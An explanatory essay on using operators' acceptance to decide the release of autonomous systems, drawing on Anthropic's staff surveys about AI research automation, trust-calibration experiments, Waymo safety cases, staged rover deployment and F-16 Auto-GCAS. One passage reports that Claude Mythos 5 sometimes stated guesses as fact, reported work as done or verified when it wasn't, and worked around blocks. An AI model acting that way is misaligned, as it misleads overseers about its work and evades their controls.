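|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | 2 called it a near-complete replacement | Reported that both had caveats and that none of the 18 thought it crossed the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 2 said it could already replace a researcher, and 3 that it probably could within three months | Contacted all five and reported that none of the 16 thought it crossed the threshold |
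| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 said it already could, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | Reported the answers without contacting anyone |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited survey participants mostly from the 30 staff who used its coding tool most, and had them spend more than two hours evaluating the model. It decided in advance that the survey would count against the model having crossed the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

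For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed a wider range of staff but set no pass mark. The survey mattered more this time because the model had passed most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule out the capability. Anthropic had good reason to follow up with the five outliers, because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with their verdicts. It found that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

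Anthropic followed up with only five of the 16 people, which was a problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and considered this a minor issue. But one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so "none of the 16" was inaccurate. Only fifteen had put the chance below 50%.

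METR thought the answer options were a more serious weakness. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at zero would have ticked the same box. Sixteen such answers can't show that the chance is very low. The form also introduced the key question by mentioning capabilities "we don't expect to see", which could have steered people towards a low answer. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for less than 1%. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the survey.

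Under the rule it had used for Opus 4.5, Anthropic did not need to persuade the five outliers to change their answers, because five out of 16 is 31% and the median productivity gain was 100%, or twofold. It could have reported a clear majority along with the minority's reasons.

Mythos Preview would have been a harder case for that rule. Five out of 18 is only 28%, but Anthropic reported that staff estimated an average productivity gain of around fourfold, so the median may have been above the old threefold limit. The company argued that individual productivity does not translate directly into faster research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that there was virtually no public information about how the company ran the survey.

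None of these votes was binding. For Opus 4.6, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. Anthropic said the finding that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers was the officer's qualitative judgement, and admitted that the basis for it was hard to make clear to outsiders. Anthropic was therefore using the accountable-officer rule, with surveys as advice. A later decision to raise a risk level, in August 2026, was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

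By June 2026, Anthropic was giving most weight to its staff's daily use of a model and to specific failures. It used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 for mistakes. In 41, the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in nine it had worked around a block instead of stopping. These counts are more informative than a vote because a reader can judge whether such mistakes would disqualify a junior researcher. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again relied on internal use but described the failures only in general terms, so outsiders have much less to check.

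## What operators' acceptance shows about the system's performance

Suppose all forty docking controllers accept the network, pass the tests of understanding and have no serious objections left. Their managers have learned something directly about the controllers, though they will probably take it as good news about the network. The controllers' acceptance is evidence that the network performs well only if operators accept good systems more often than bad ones.

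If a good system is one that is trustworthy enough for its task, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operators accept it | Operators reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good system** | The organisation gets the benefit | Disuse: the benefit goes to waste |
| **Bad system** | Misuse: operators rely on it when they shouldn't | Operators keep a bad system out |

Counting operators' votes shows whether they accept a system, but not whether it is reliable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 terms "misuse" and "disuse" as over-reliance and under-reliance, and includes their term "abuse" for imposing automation without regard to the people affected. Over-trust leads to misuse and under-trust to disuse. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the situation.

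### Over-trust

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

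The first ten mammograms resemble an acceptance trial in easy conditions. If the researchers had asked the radiologists for a verdict then, many would probably have accepted a product that went on to be wrong 30% of the time. The researchers chose that error rate, so the experiment shows how much influence wrong advice can have on experts, but not how often it misleads them in hospitals.

Operators who are keener to accept a system may be less likely to notice its faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had a more favourable attitude to AI, or if correcting them took extra effort.

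The risk is greater in difficult cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

Training may help people reject wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. In the easier rounds, where they could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages also count trials with correct advice in the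 total. In trials with wrong advice alone, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. However, the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so training is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Under-trust

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Their final accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on how much of the AI's reasoning they saw, compared with the 75% they could have expected by always following the advice.

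Doctors have also gained little from a model that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors who worked without it. These scores don't show whether the doctors disbelieved the model or asked it the wrong questions.

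Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public each rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates how often they under-trusted the AI. The count for cadets covers 516 trials, which is about the number of easier trials in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 10 × 0.44 / 2 ≈ 519), so it seems to include many trials in which cadets kept an answer that already matched the advice.

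Experienced operators may be especially prone to disuse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, people who reported more professional experience relied on the AI less. This protected them from its errors, but the researchers warn that it may also lead experts to underuse accurate advice. Time pressure increased the AI's influence.

On some tasks, rejecting correct AI advice does more harm than following wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams in a question-answering contest missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, and gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice 1.7% of the time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

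The same people can reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues' participants rejected 28% of the AI's correct advice and accepted 61% of its wrong advice. The researchers showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the car's photographs and from its specifications. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75%, but participants also overrode less of the wrong advice, 36% instead of 42%. They had become more willing to agree with the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes, and a programme that measured only acceptance would have recorded this as an improvement.

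These experiments measure reliance on single pieces of advice, whereas a release criterion requires a judgment of the whole system, so they are indirect evidence about acceptance. They do show that agreement with a system can be a poor indicator of whether the system is right.

### How much one acceptance is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a manager should learn from an operator's verdict. Let G mean that the system is good and A that an operator accepts it. Then

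P(G | A) = P(A | G) P(G) / [P(A | G) P(G) + P(A | not G) P(not G)].

Suppose that after engineering tests, the probability that the docking network is good is 0.7, and that operators accept 90% of good systems and 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 such networks, 70 would be good and 30 bad. Operators would accept 63 of the good ones and 9 of the bad ones. Since 63 of the 72 accepted networks are good, acceptance raises the probability that the docking network is good from 0.7 to 63/72 = 0.875.

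If operators accept 60% of bad networks, they let through 18 instead of 9, and the probability that an accepted network is good rises only to 63/81, or about 0.78.

| Share of bad systems that operators accept | Probability that the system is good after acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last row, operators accept good and bad systems equally often, so their verdict provides no evidence of performance. In the other two rows, a rejection changes the probability that the system is good much more than an acceptance does, because operators seldom reject a good system. A manager who dismisses one controller's rejection because another controller accepted the system is giving the two verdicts equal weight when the rejection deserves more.

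The length of a trial can determine which row applies. Suppose a bad network strikes its target once in every fifty approaches on average. A controller who watches twenty ordinary approaches has a 0.98^20, or 67%, chance of seeing no collision. If everyone who sees a collision rejects the network, and 90% of those who see none accept it, as they would a good network, then 0.9 × 67% = 60% of controllers accept the bad network. After 54 approaches, 30% would accept it. Staging the conditions that cause collisions would lower the acceptance rate in far fewer approaches.

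A programme can also measure how often controllers accept a faulty network by asking some of them to judge a version that engineers have deliberately made worse. If 12 out of 20 accept it in the simulator, the rough estimate is 60% for faults of that kind. The controllers must not know which version they have, and the organisers should tell them afterwards.

### Can many operators all be wrong?

With the 30% figure, a second, independent acceptance raises the probability that the network is good from 0.875 to about 0.95. If the second controller only repeats the first one's opinion, the probability stays at 0.875.

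The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how quickly independent opinions can add up. Suppose eleven judges decide whether a system is good, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11.

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The sum is about 0.92, so the majority is right much more often than any one judge. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

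Operators' opinions are rarely independent, though. Suppose all eleven judges watch the same demonstration. It is representative four times in five, and each judge then has an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise it is misleading, and each has only a 30% chance. A single judge is still right 70% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. The majority is right about 99% of the time after a representative demonstration but only 8% of the time after a misleading one, so it is right about 81% of the time overall.

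More judges would not help, because as the group grows, its accuracy settles at 80%, which is how often the demonstration is representative. A second, different demonstration would help more than spending the same money to invite another hundred people to the first.

Condorcet's result also reverses when judges are wrong more often than right. If each of the eleven has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has only a 25% chance. A rare fault can easily make operators wrong this often. In the earlier example of an error that occurs once in 500 hours, each operator had a 92% chance of never seeing it in a 40-hour trial. If that error makes the system unfit for use, nearly every operator will wrongly accept the system, and a large majority in favour of it is very weak evidence that it is fit.

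Agreement can persuade people even when it carries no information. Mishra and colleagues designed their task so that the AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not its assessment of the photographs matched its assessment of the specifications. Participants who could see that the two assessments agreed still followed the advice more often. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when several AIs agreed on a wrong one. A unanimous vote could sway a release panel in the same way.

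### Preferences and performance

People often prefer a system for reasons that have little to do with how well it performs. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had people play a game with an AI partner, catching moving targets to earn points for their team. One partner, called Ignorant, planned its moves without taking the human into account. It scored more points than any other AI partner, but players chose it in only 20% of comparisons when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful.

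Neither the human's score nor the AI's noticeably affected which partners players chose. Players preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own. When targets were scarce, they also disliked partners that took targets the players were already chasing.

Teams lost few points, if any, with the partner players preferred. Omit, a more considerate partner, won 65% of comparisons when targets were scarce, and its teams scored almost as many points as Ignorant's. When targets were plentiful, it won 62%, and its teams did slightly but not significantly better than Ignorant's. Players may also have had good reason to want a partner that left them something to do, because their own performance was worst alongside Ignorant. Control-room operators who rarely act may be out of practice when the system fails.

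People also like having control over a system. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people strongly preferred AI partners whose settings they could adjust. They rated these partners as more effective, even though the comparison held actual performance constant. When operators call a system effective, they may therefore be responding partly to the control it gives them.

People can also misjudge how a tool affects their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their completion times by 20%, but it had increased them by 19%.

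The earlier finding of a slowdown is out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because its sample left out some of the developers and tasks that benefit most. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. By 2026, users may well have been right that AI sped up their work, but their opinions are still a poor substitute for measuring how long tasks take.

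### The argument that acceptance is necessary

One argument for an acceptance criterion is that a tool nobody uses brings no benefit, however well it performs. This argument is persuasive for optional decision aids such as the FAA's.

However, the benefit depends on use, and people can use a compulsory tool without accepting it. A tool that helps each operator separately brings some benefit even when only half of them use it. The argument therefore supports some minimum level of use, which depends on the tool, but not a demand that everyone accept it. It also has no bearing on whether the tool is safe.

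### Release based on evidence of risk

Another view is that release should depend on the risk that remains after testing, whatever operators think. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes this approach. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a new version is ready.

Several of the release criteria compare the vehicle with human drivers. One requires the software to avoid or soften collisions well enough, compared with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver, in simulated conflicts that other road users start. Another compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and stops that block the road. Some assess the company's own work, such as whether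 engineers have finished their safety analyses and resolved known problems on time.

None of Waymo's twelve release criteria measures whether riders or staff accept the vehicle. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation. The specialist responsible for each method reports its results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides and is accountable for the decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release.

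A safety case serves a related purpose. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument starts with the claim that the system is safe enough and divides it into smaller claims, such as that the developers have found and dealt with all the hazardous situations. An accountable officer can then approve or reject the case. At Waymo, the team that writes the case is independent of the people who run the safety tests, which makes it harder for people to overlook weaknesses in their own work.

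This is a much better basis for judging performance than a poll. But unlike Waymo's vehicles, which have no driver, the docking network has controllers who might override it at the wrong moment. Suppose the network strikes its target once in 1,000 approaches and controllers docking by hand strike it five times. If distrustful controllers take over a fifth of approaches at random, the combined rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 collisions per 1,000, almost double the network's own rate. Conversely, if the safety case assumes that controllers will catch half of the network's failures, but they trust it too much and catch none, collisions will be twice as frequent as predicted.

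Evidence of risk should therefore include how operators behave with the system. Their objections also belong in a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for UK defence, build such arguments around "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support it. If a controller has seen the chaser drift towards the target in glare, that rebuts the claim that it approaches safely. If another points out that nobody has tested the system with a spinning target, that undercuts the claim without showing it to be false. Whoever writes the safety case would have to answer both objections, even if the other 38 controllers were satisfied.

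Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of acceptable risk as given in their method, because it depends partly on ethics and law. Favarò and colleagues likewise publish Waymo's criteria without the numerical targets, so an outsider can see what the company measures but not how good a result has to be.

### Replacing a decision

Meyer objects specifically to seeking acceptance from the person whose decisions the system is meant to take over. Meyer's example is the traffic officer who directed cars at a junction before there were automatic signals. If the city had given the officer a timer and told him to switch the traffic whenever it went off, he would have had to hold back cars while the road was clear, and would have rejected the timer as less capable than he was.

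At many junctions, an officer worked the traffic signal by hand during busy periods, and a timer ran it alone at quiet times, when inefficiency mattered less. Once the signals had improved, cities used them to replace officers at busy junctions as well. Meyer concludes that automation can't gradually take over human judgement while the human is still making the decision. Developers should decide early whether they are building an aid or a replacement, and seek operators' acceptance only for an aid. Meyer expected air traffic controllers to reject a planned successor to pFAST that would also have suggested headings and altitudes.

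Controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions when these were replayed to them, which suggests that even a very good replacement would meet frequent objections. People whose jobs are at stake also have a reason to find fault.

But replacement is seldom complete. Meyer notes that police officers still take over from traffic lights in unusual conditions, and that aircraft, unlike cars, can't stop and wait. If controllers have to step in when the docking network fails, they are still its operators and need to understand it and be willing to supervise it. A manager could also call almost any unpopular tool a replacement to ignore complaints, which would come close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. Meyer's argument is strongest where nobody has to step in when the system fails. Even there, the people it replaces may know about hazards its designers missed, so the programme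 should ask them what could go wrong without giving them a vote on release.

### Whether the standards are too high

*Certifying for Operate Safely*, by Baker and Balfour, describes how a small boat in the Royal Navy's experiments with uncrewed boats was certified. The boat could run by remote control with nobody aboard. In October 2023, certifiers approved it only for experiments in limited areas, whereas a crewed frigate can carry more than 120 people in very heavy seas and perform military operations. Baker and Balfour suspect that certifiers demand more of autonomous vessels than of crewed ones because they don't trust autonomous vessels, so their complaint is more about regulators' trust than operators'.

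Baker and Balfour also found that the standard was unclear. The team running one demonstration had a trial plan with success criteria, but the regulators watching had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe. The regulators' caution could even add risk. In one operating mode, the rules required someone aboard to press the emergency stop, and a second person in case the first fell overboard. Baker and Balfour cite research suggesting that crews who only supervise can become complacent and lose practical experience. They want minimum benchmarks that depend on a vessel's size and purpose but leave some room for engineering judgement.

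Their evidence comes mainly from one boat, and both worked for organisations that wanted such boats certified. A higher standard may also be justified. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, point out that autonomous systems bring new dangers, such as hacking, and could cause fewer everyday accidents but worse catastrophes. Historical data is also too scarce for a fair comparison with human operators, who vary widely. And if a new system only has to match the old one, developers may miss the chance to make it much safer.

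The complaint about unclear standards is harder to answer. A regulator or operator who can't say what would be good enough can always ask for another trial. Before the docking trials begin, the programme could ask controllers what collision rate they would tolerate from a colleague and from the network. If they would tolerate one collision in 1,000 approaches from a colleague but only one in 10,000 from the network, they should explain the difference. A good reason would be that a single software fault could affect every spacecraft at once. Unfamiliarity would be a weaker reason, and more experience with the network might remove it.

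## Releasing in stages and renewing acceptance after changes

Some controllers may distrust the docking network only because it is unfamiliar, and the obvious remedy is to let them use it. But if the organisation won't release the network until everyone has accepted it, they can use it only in simulators, which only partly substitute for real operations.

A practical approach is to release the system in stages, giving it a little more authority at each one. The results of each stage help to determine whether it gets more. *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) describes the usual order at a site as trials, then remote control, then full autonomy. Full safety documentation is unlikely to exist when the trials begin, so the paper recommends extra precautions at first, which the site can relax as confidence grows.

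For the docking network, the stages could look like this, with numbers chosen only as examples.

| Stage | What the network does | Who judges it | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Plans each approach while a controller docks by hand | Eight controllers at one site | Engineers have explained or fixed every plan that a controller called unsafe in 100 approaches |
| Action with permission | Proposes each phase of the approach and waits for approval | Controllers at two sites | Nine in ten accept it at each site, and they catch flawed plans in a simulator |
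| Action within automatic limits | Docks by itself with a cooperative target in good light, while a separate program stops it at set limits | All forty controllers | Nine in ten accept it at each site and pass the takeover test, and collisions stay below the agreed rate |
| Wider authority | Docks with other targets and in poor light | All forty controllers | A separate verdict for each new task |

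Each verdict covers only the authority that controllers have seen the network use. A controller who accepts it in shadow mode has accepted its plans but has not relied on it to carry one out. Each stage needs a condition, such as a collision, that triggers a return to an earlier stage. Without that condition, managers would have to argue during a crisis about whether to go back.

### Shadow mode and the Mars rovers

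In shadow mode, a system works on real inputs and shows what it would do without doing it. NASA's engineers took this approach with AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for a Mars rover's instruments to examine. AEGIS saves time after a drive because the rover doesn't have to wait for scientists on Earth to see pictures of its new surroundings and pick a target. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the team gradually let AEGIS carry out more of the steps in planning an observation before letting it make one.

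NASA first uploaded AEGIS to the rover Opportunity in December 2009, nearly six years into its mission. The rover had achieved its main goals by then, so the ground team was more willing to take a risk. AEGIS found targets in images from the navigation camera and took close-up pictures of them. NASA has used it routinely on a second rover, Curiosity, since May 2016. After these successes, NASA included it in the primary mission of a third, Perseverance.

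Moving AEGIS to Curiosity increased the risk, because there it aims a laser that can vaporise the surface of rock and could damage the rover. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* describes how the team gained acceptance for it. They built new checks into AEGIS to stop it from aiming at the rover, and left all the existing checks in place. Opportunity's record reassured the engineers, since much of the software was the same. It was less reassuring to the scientists who ran the laser, most of whom had not worked on Opportunity, so the team had to show them separately that AEGIS was safe. On Perseverance, the operators started with a basic set of options and got the rest once they had more experience.

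From the time Perseverance landed, its operators planned the rover's days with a ground tool that used the same scheduling logic as the later onboard software. When the onboard version arrived, they already knew how it was likely to arrange a day's work.

Shadow mode does not show what would happen if the system's decisions were carried out. Suppose the docking network would have slowed down 60 metres from the target, but the controller did not. From then on, the network is planning for the controller's approach, and nobody can tell how its own would have ended. Controllers also risk nothing by approving a plan that nobody will carry out, so their approval is only weak evidence of trust.

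Controllers should write down their own plan before they see the network's, so that the network's plan does not influence theirs. But the programme should not require the two plans to match. Controllers in the MUFASA experiment rejected about a quarter of their own earlier solutions, so some disagreement is normal.

### Asking permission, then working within limits

At the next stage, the system acts only after a person approves. Orbital Express, a US mission in 2007, used this method to test whether one satellite could capture and service another without human help. At first, the spacecraft stopped after every scripted command and waited for ground controllers to confirm the next one. Controllers removed these pauses in steps over about four months. In the final test, the servicing satellite flew around its target, captured it, and transferred fuel and a battery without pausing.

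Too many approval requests can be harmful. On the International Space Station, software that helps run the robotic arms required approval so often that it raised the risk of complacency, according to *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*. A controller who has approved 200 good plans in a row may well approve the next one without reading it. The docking programme could check for this by slipping flawed plans into simulator sessions and counting how many controllers catch. If controllers miss most of the flawed plans, the approvals add delay but little safety.

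A system that has earned some trust can then act on its own within automatic limits, like those that stop Curiosity when it tilts too far. Operators can also set limits in advance, for example by choosing a rover's destination and marking areas it must avoid, then letting the software choose the path. AEGIS once received a picture of the sky because of a fault in the rover's mast. It found no rocks and stopped, without pointing the instrument or firing the laser. An event like this can teach operators more than another routine success, because it shows how the system behaves when something goes wrong.

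Operators may widen the system's authority themselves if they are free to. The European Space Agency tested an autonomous rover in Chile's Atacama Desert to prepare for a Mars mission. Hobbs and colleagues report that the rover performed as expected for several days, and that the team learned to trust it and began giving it complex, high-level tasks. This change in how the team worked is good evidence of acceptance, but much weaker evidence that the rover deserved the extra authority, since a rare error could easily not occur in a few days.

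### Mixing real and simulated spacecraft

Docking in orbit is hard to test in stages because the last few metres are the most dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe a solution, borrowed from drone testing, that combines real spacecraft in orbit with hardware on the ground and simulated spacecraft.

The testers begin by simulating both spacecraft, then move to a test rig on the ground. Next, a real chaser spacecraft in orbit approaches a simulated target. After that, two real spacecraft might fly 50 kilometres apart while behaving as though they were 1 kilometre apart, so that a simulated collision does no damage. The two spacecraft fly close together only after all the earlier tests have gone well.

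Controllers can therefore supervise a real spacecraft, with real thrusters and communication delays, before anyone risks a crash. But a camera 50 kilometres from its target can't see what it would see at 1 kilometre, so the testers have to supply artificial images. If real glare confuses the network, they may not find out until the final step.

### A phased method for the Moon

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* combines lessons from Waymo's taxis, AI in aviation, the space station, Orbital Express and the Mars rovers into a general four-phase method. It applies this method to the lunar lander's robotic arm described earlier.

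- **Phase 0:** Engineers test the hardware and software on Earth, partly in a simulator that they have adjusted to match physical tests.
- **Phase I:** People on Earth operate the arm. The software watches for problems and may suggest plans.
- **Phase II:** The software operates the arm, while a person approves its plans and can stop it.
- **Phase III:** The software works by itself, and people check on it from time to time.

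People and software do the same tasks at the same site in Phases I and II, so the team can compare them directly and investigate any unexpected difference. The tasks start with single actions, such as finding a handle or gripping it, and build up to sequences. If the arm grips successfully in 90% of attempts, the plan also needs a tested response for the other 10%.

The minimum of ten trials for most tasks is very low. Even if the arm succeeds in all ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The paper mentions 99.7% success as a possible target, which would take about 1,000 successes in a row to support at the same confidence. The stakes are low, though, because the arm can't reach anyone else's equipment and the autonomous tests come after the main mission.

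Adding operators' ratings to the plan would take little effort. The same people operate the arm in Phase I and supervise it in Phase II, so the team could ask for their ratings at the end of each phase.

### F-16 pilots and an automatic rescue system

The best evidence on how acceptance develops after release comes from fighter pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, a manoeuvre known as a fly-up.

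According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation by US military researchers on the website of ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, Auto-GCAS had been in development since at least 1983 and met "fierce resistance from the pilot community". Air Combat Command reports that tests ending in 2010 included 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. The system entered service in late 2014.

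Air Force researchers then followed pilots' trust in it for several years. *Trust in Automation Research* (Lyons, 2017) presented results from the first two years, which covered 13 bases. Lyons later helped write the trust scale. By 2018 the study had sampled about 500 F-16 pilots, according to slides on the National Academies website.

The table shows how many pilots took part and how strongly their trust correlated with their other opinions, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

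| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey replies | 142 | 100 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 |
| Link between trust and perceived performance | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Link between trust and perceived benefits | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Link between trust and the belief that the system was designed to help | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Link between trust and claimed understanding | 0.23 | 0.16 (not significant) |

Pilots' trust depended mainly on how well they thought the system worked, and little on whether they thought they understood it. Lyons suggests that this may partly be a ceiling effect. If nearly everyone claims to understand a system very well, the answers vary too little to show a link with trust. Either way, a programme that needs both acceptance and understanding can't assume that one will lead to the other.

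*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) concluded from the first year's interviews that pilots generally received the system well. That is a big change from the early resistance, but it is hard to measure because the study began after release and has no earlier ratings for comparison, and Lyons's slides give correlations instead of average trust for each year.

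### How stories spread through the squadrons

By April 2017, Auto-GCAS had saved four aircraft and was installed on more than 600 F-16s, so hardly any pilots had experienced a save. Most learned about saves from colleagues or cockpit videos. Lyons found that these stories were widespread by the second year, and lists the videos among the main reasons pilots trusted the system. The stories also reached the developers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a meeting between the squadron that had tested the system and a pilot who had lost consciousness in flight and survived because of the system.

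A save is evidence that the system works when a pilot needs it. But when a hundred pilots have watched the same four videos, their opinions of the system are not independent. The videos also leave out unwanted fly-ups, which happen when the pilot is in no danger. Lyons recommends sharing both failures and successes, and warns that second-hand knowledge can destroy trust as well as build it.

A former member of a test squadron told Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, that the squadron had three unwanted fly-ups in 1,000 flying hours. This is one person's recollection, and test pilots fly unusual manoeuvres. But if the rate were typical, a pilot who flew 200 hours a year would have a 45% chance of at least one in that time. A squadron of 25 such pilots would have about 15 a year, so everyone would soon hear of one.

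Hobbs and colleagues review research in which one pilot predicted that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch an automated system off. They also report that people often assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it errs. That does not seem to have happened with Auto-GCAS. Pilots told Lyons's team that it rarely got in their way, and squadrons treated activations as opportunities to learn. Many pilots had distrusted earlier warning systems, so they may have expected some mistakes from the start.

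Pilots could also trigger the recovery manoeuvre themselves, which is a good way to give everyone first-hand experience of a rare event. It shows how the aircraft recovers, but not whether the system will recognise danger in time.

If the Air Force had required universal acceptance before release, early resistance would probably have kept Auto-GCAS out of service. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The manufacturer has an interest in that count, but even a few saves are a strong argument against letting sceptical operators veto a system before they have used it. The Air Force still had reason to listen to the sceptics, since some of their early objections may have been right about the early versions. Researchers interviewed and surveyed pilots extensively, and engineers revised the design in stages.

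### What should reopen the question

Operators accept a particular system at a particular place and time. Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Wang criticises models that treat trust as static, arguing that trust and the behaviour that depends on it vary as conditions change. A verdict from two years ago may therefore no longer describe what operators think.

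Hobbs and colleagues summarise a scale for machine learning in which a level 9 system returns to level 7 if monitoring or user feedback leads to any change in it. At level 7, a team tests the system in specific scenarios. It then has to pass level 8 again, with stress tests and a decision by the panel of stakeholders. The trust scale has no such rule, so a system could in theory reach TrRL9 and keep that rating through any number of updates.

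The rule is cautious, but it treats correcting a spelling mistake the same as retraining a network. It also gives developers a reason to leave faults alone, since they lose two levels when they fix one. And it covers only changes prompted by monitoring or feedback, although an upgrade that developers make for their own reasons can alter the system just as much. A better test is whether a change could affect what the system does or what operators believe about it.

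A software update can change how a system behaves. If such updates are frequent, McDermid and Parsons want staff to have regular briefings. They count changes to data as updates, since a new map or new training data can alter behaviour even if the program stays the same. They also warn about fleets in which some machines run the new version and others the old. A controller who supervises two chasers in such a fleet has to remember which version each one runs.

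**A new site** has its own layout, staff and problems, such as places where radio signals drop out. pFAST failed when the FAA tried to move it to sites beyond Dallas/Fort Worth. The lunar method requires recertification whenever the surroundings change, but allows some credit for earlier trials. For example, if a second, smaller rover arrives in the work area, the first may have to repeat its driving trials but not necessarily its arm trials.

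An acceptance verdict goes out of date as new operators join, even if the system never changes. If 15% of the forty controllers leave each year, about 25 of them will remain after three years. Each newcomer should complete the same approaches as everyone else and then give a verdict.

Newcomers may also be less able to spot mistakes. Software that plans movements for the space station's robotic arms makes few errors, but they are often subtle, and only experts tend to notice them. NASA is still working out how much new staff should learn to do by hand before they use the software. Docking controllers who have never docked by hand might accept the network more readily than their predecessors because they know less about what can go wrong.

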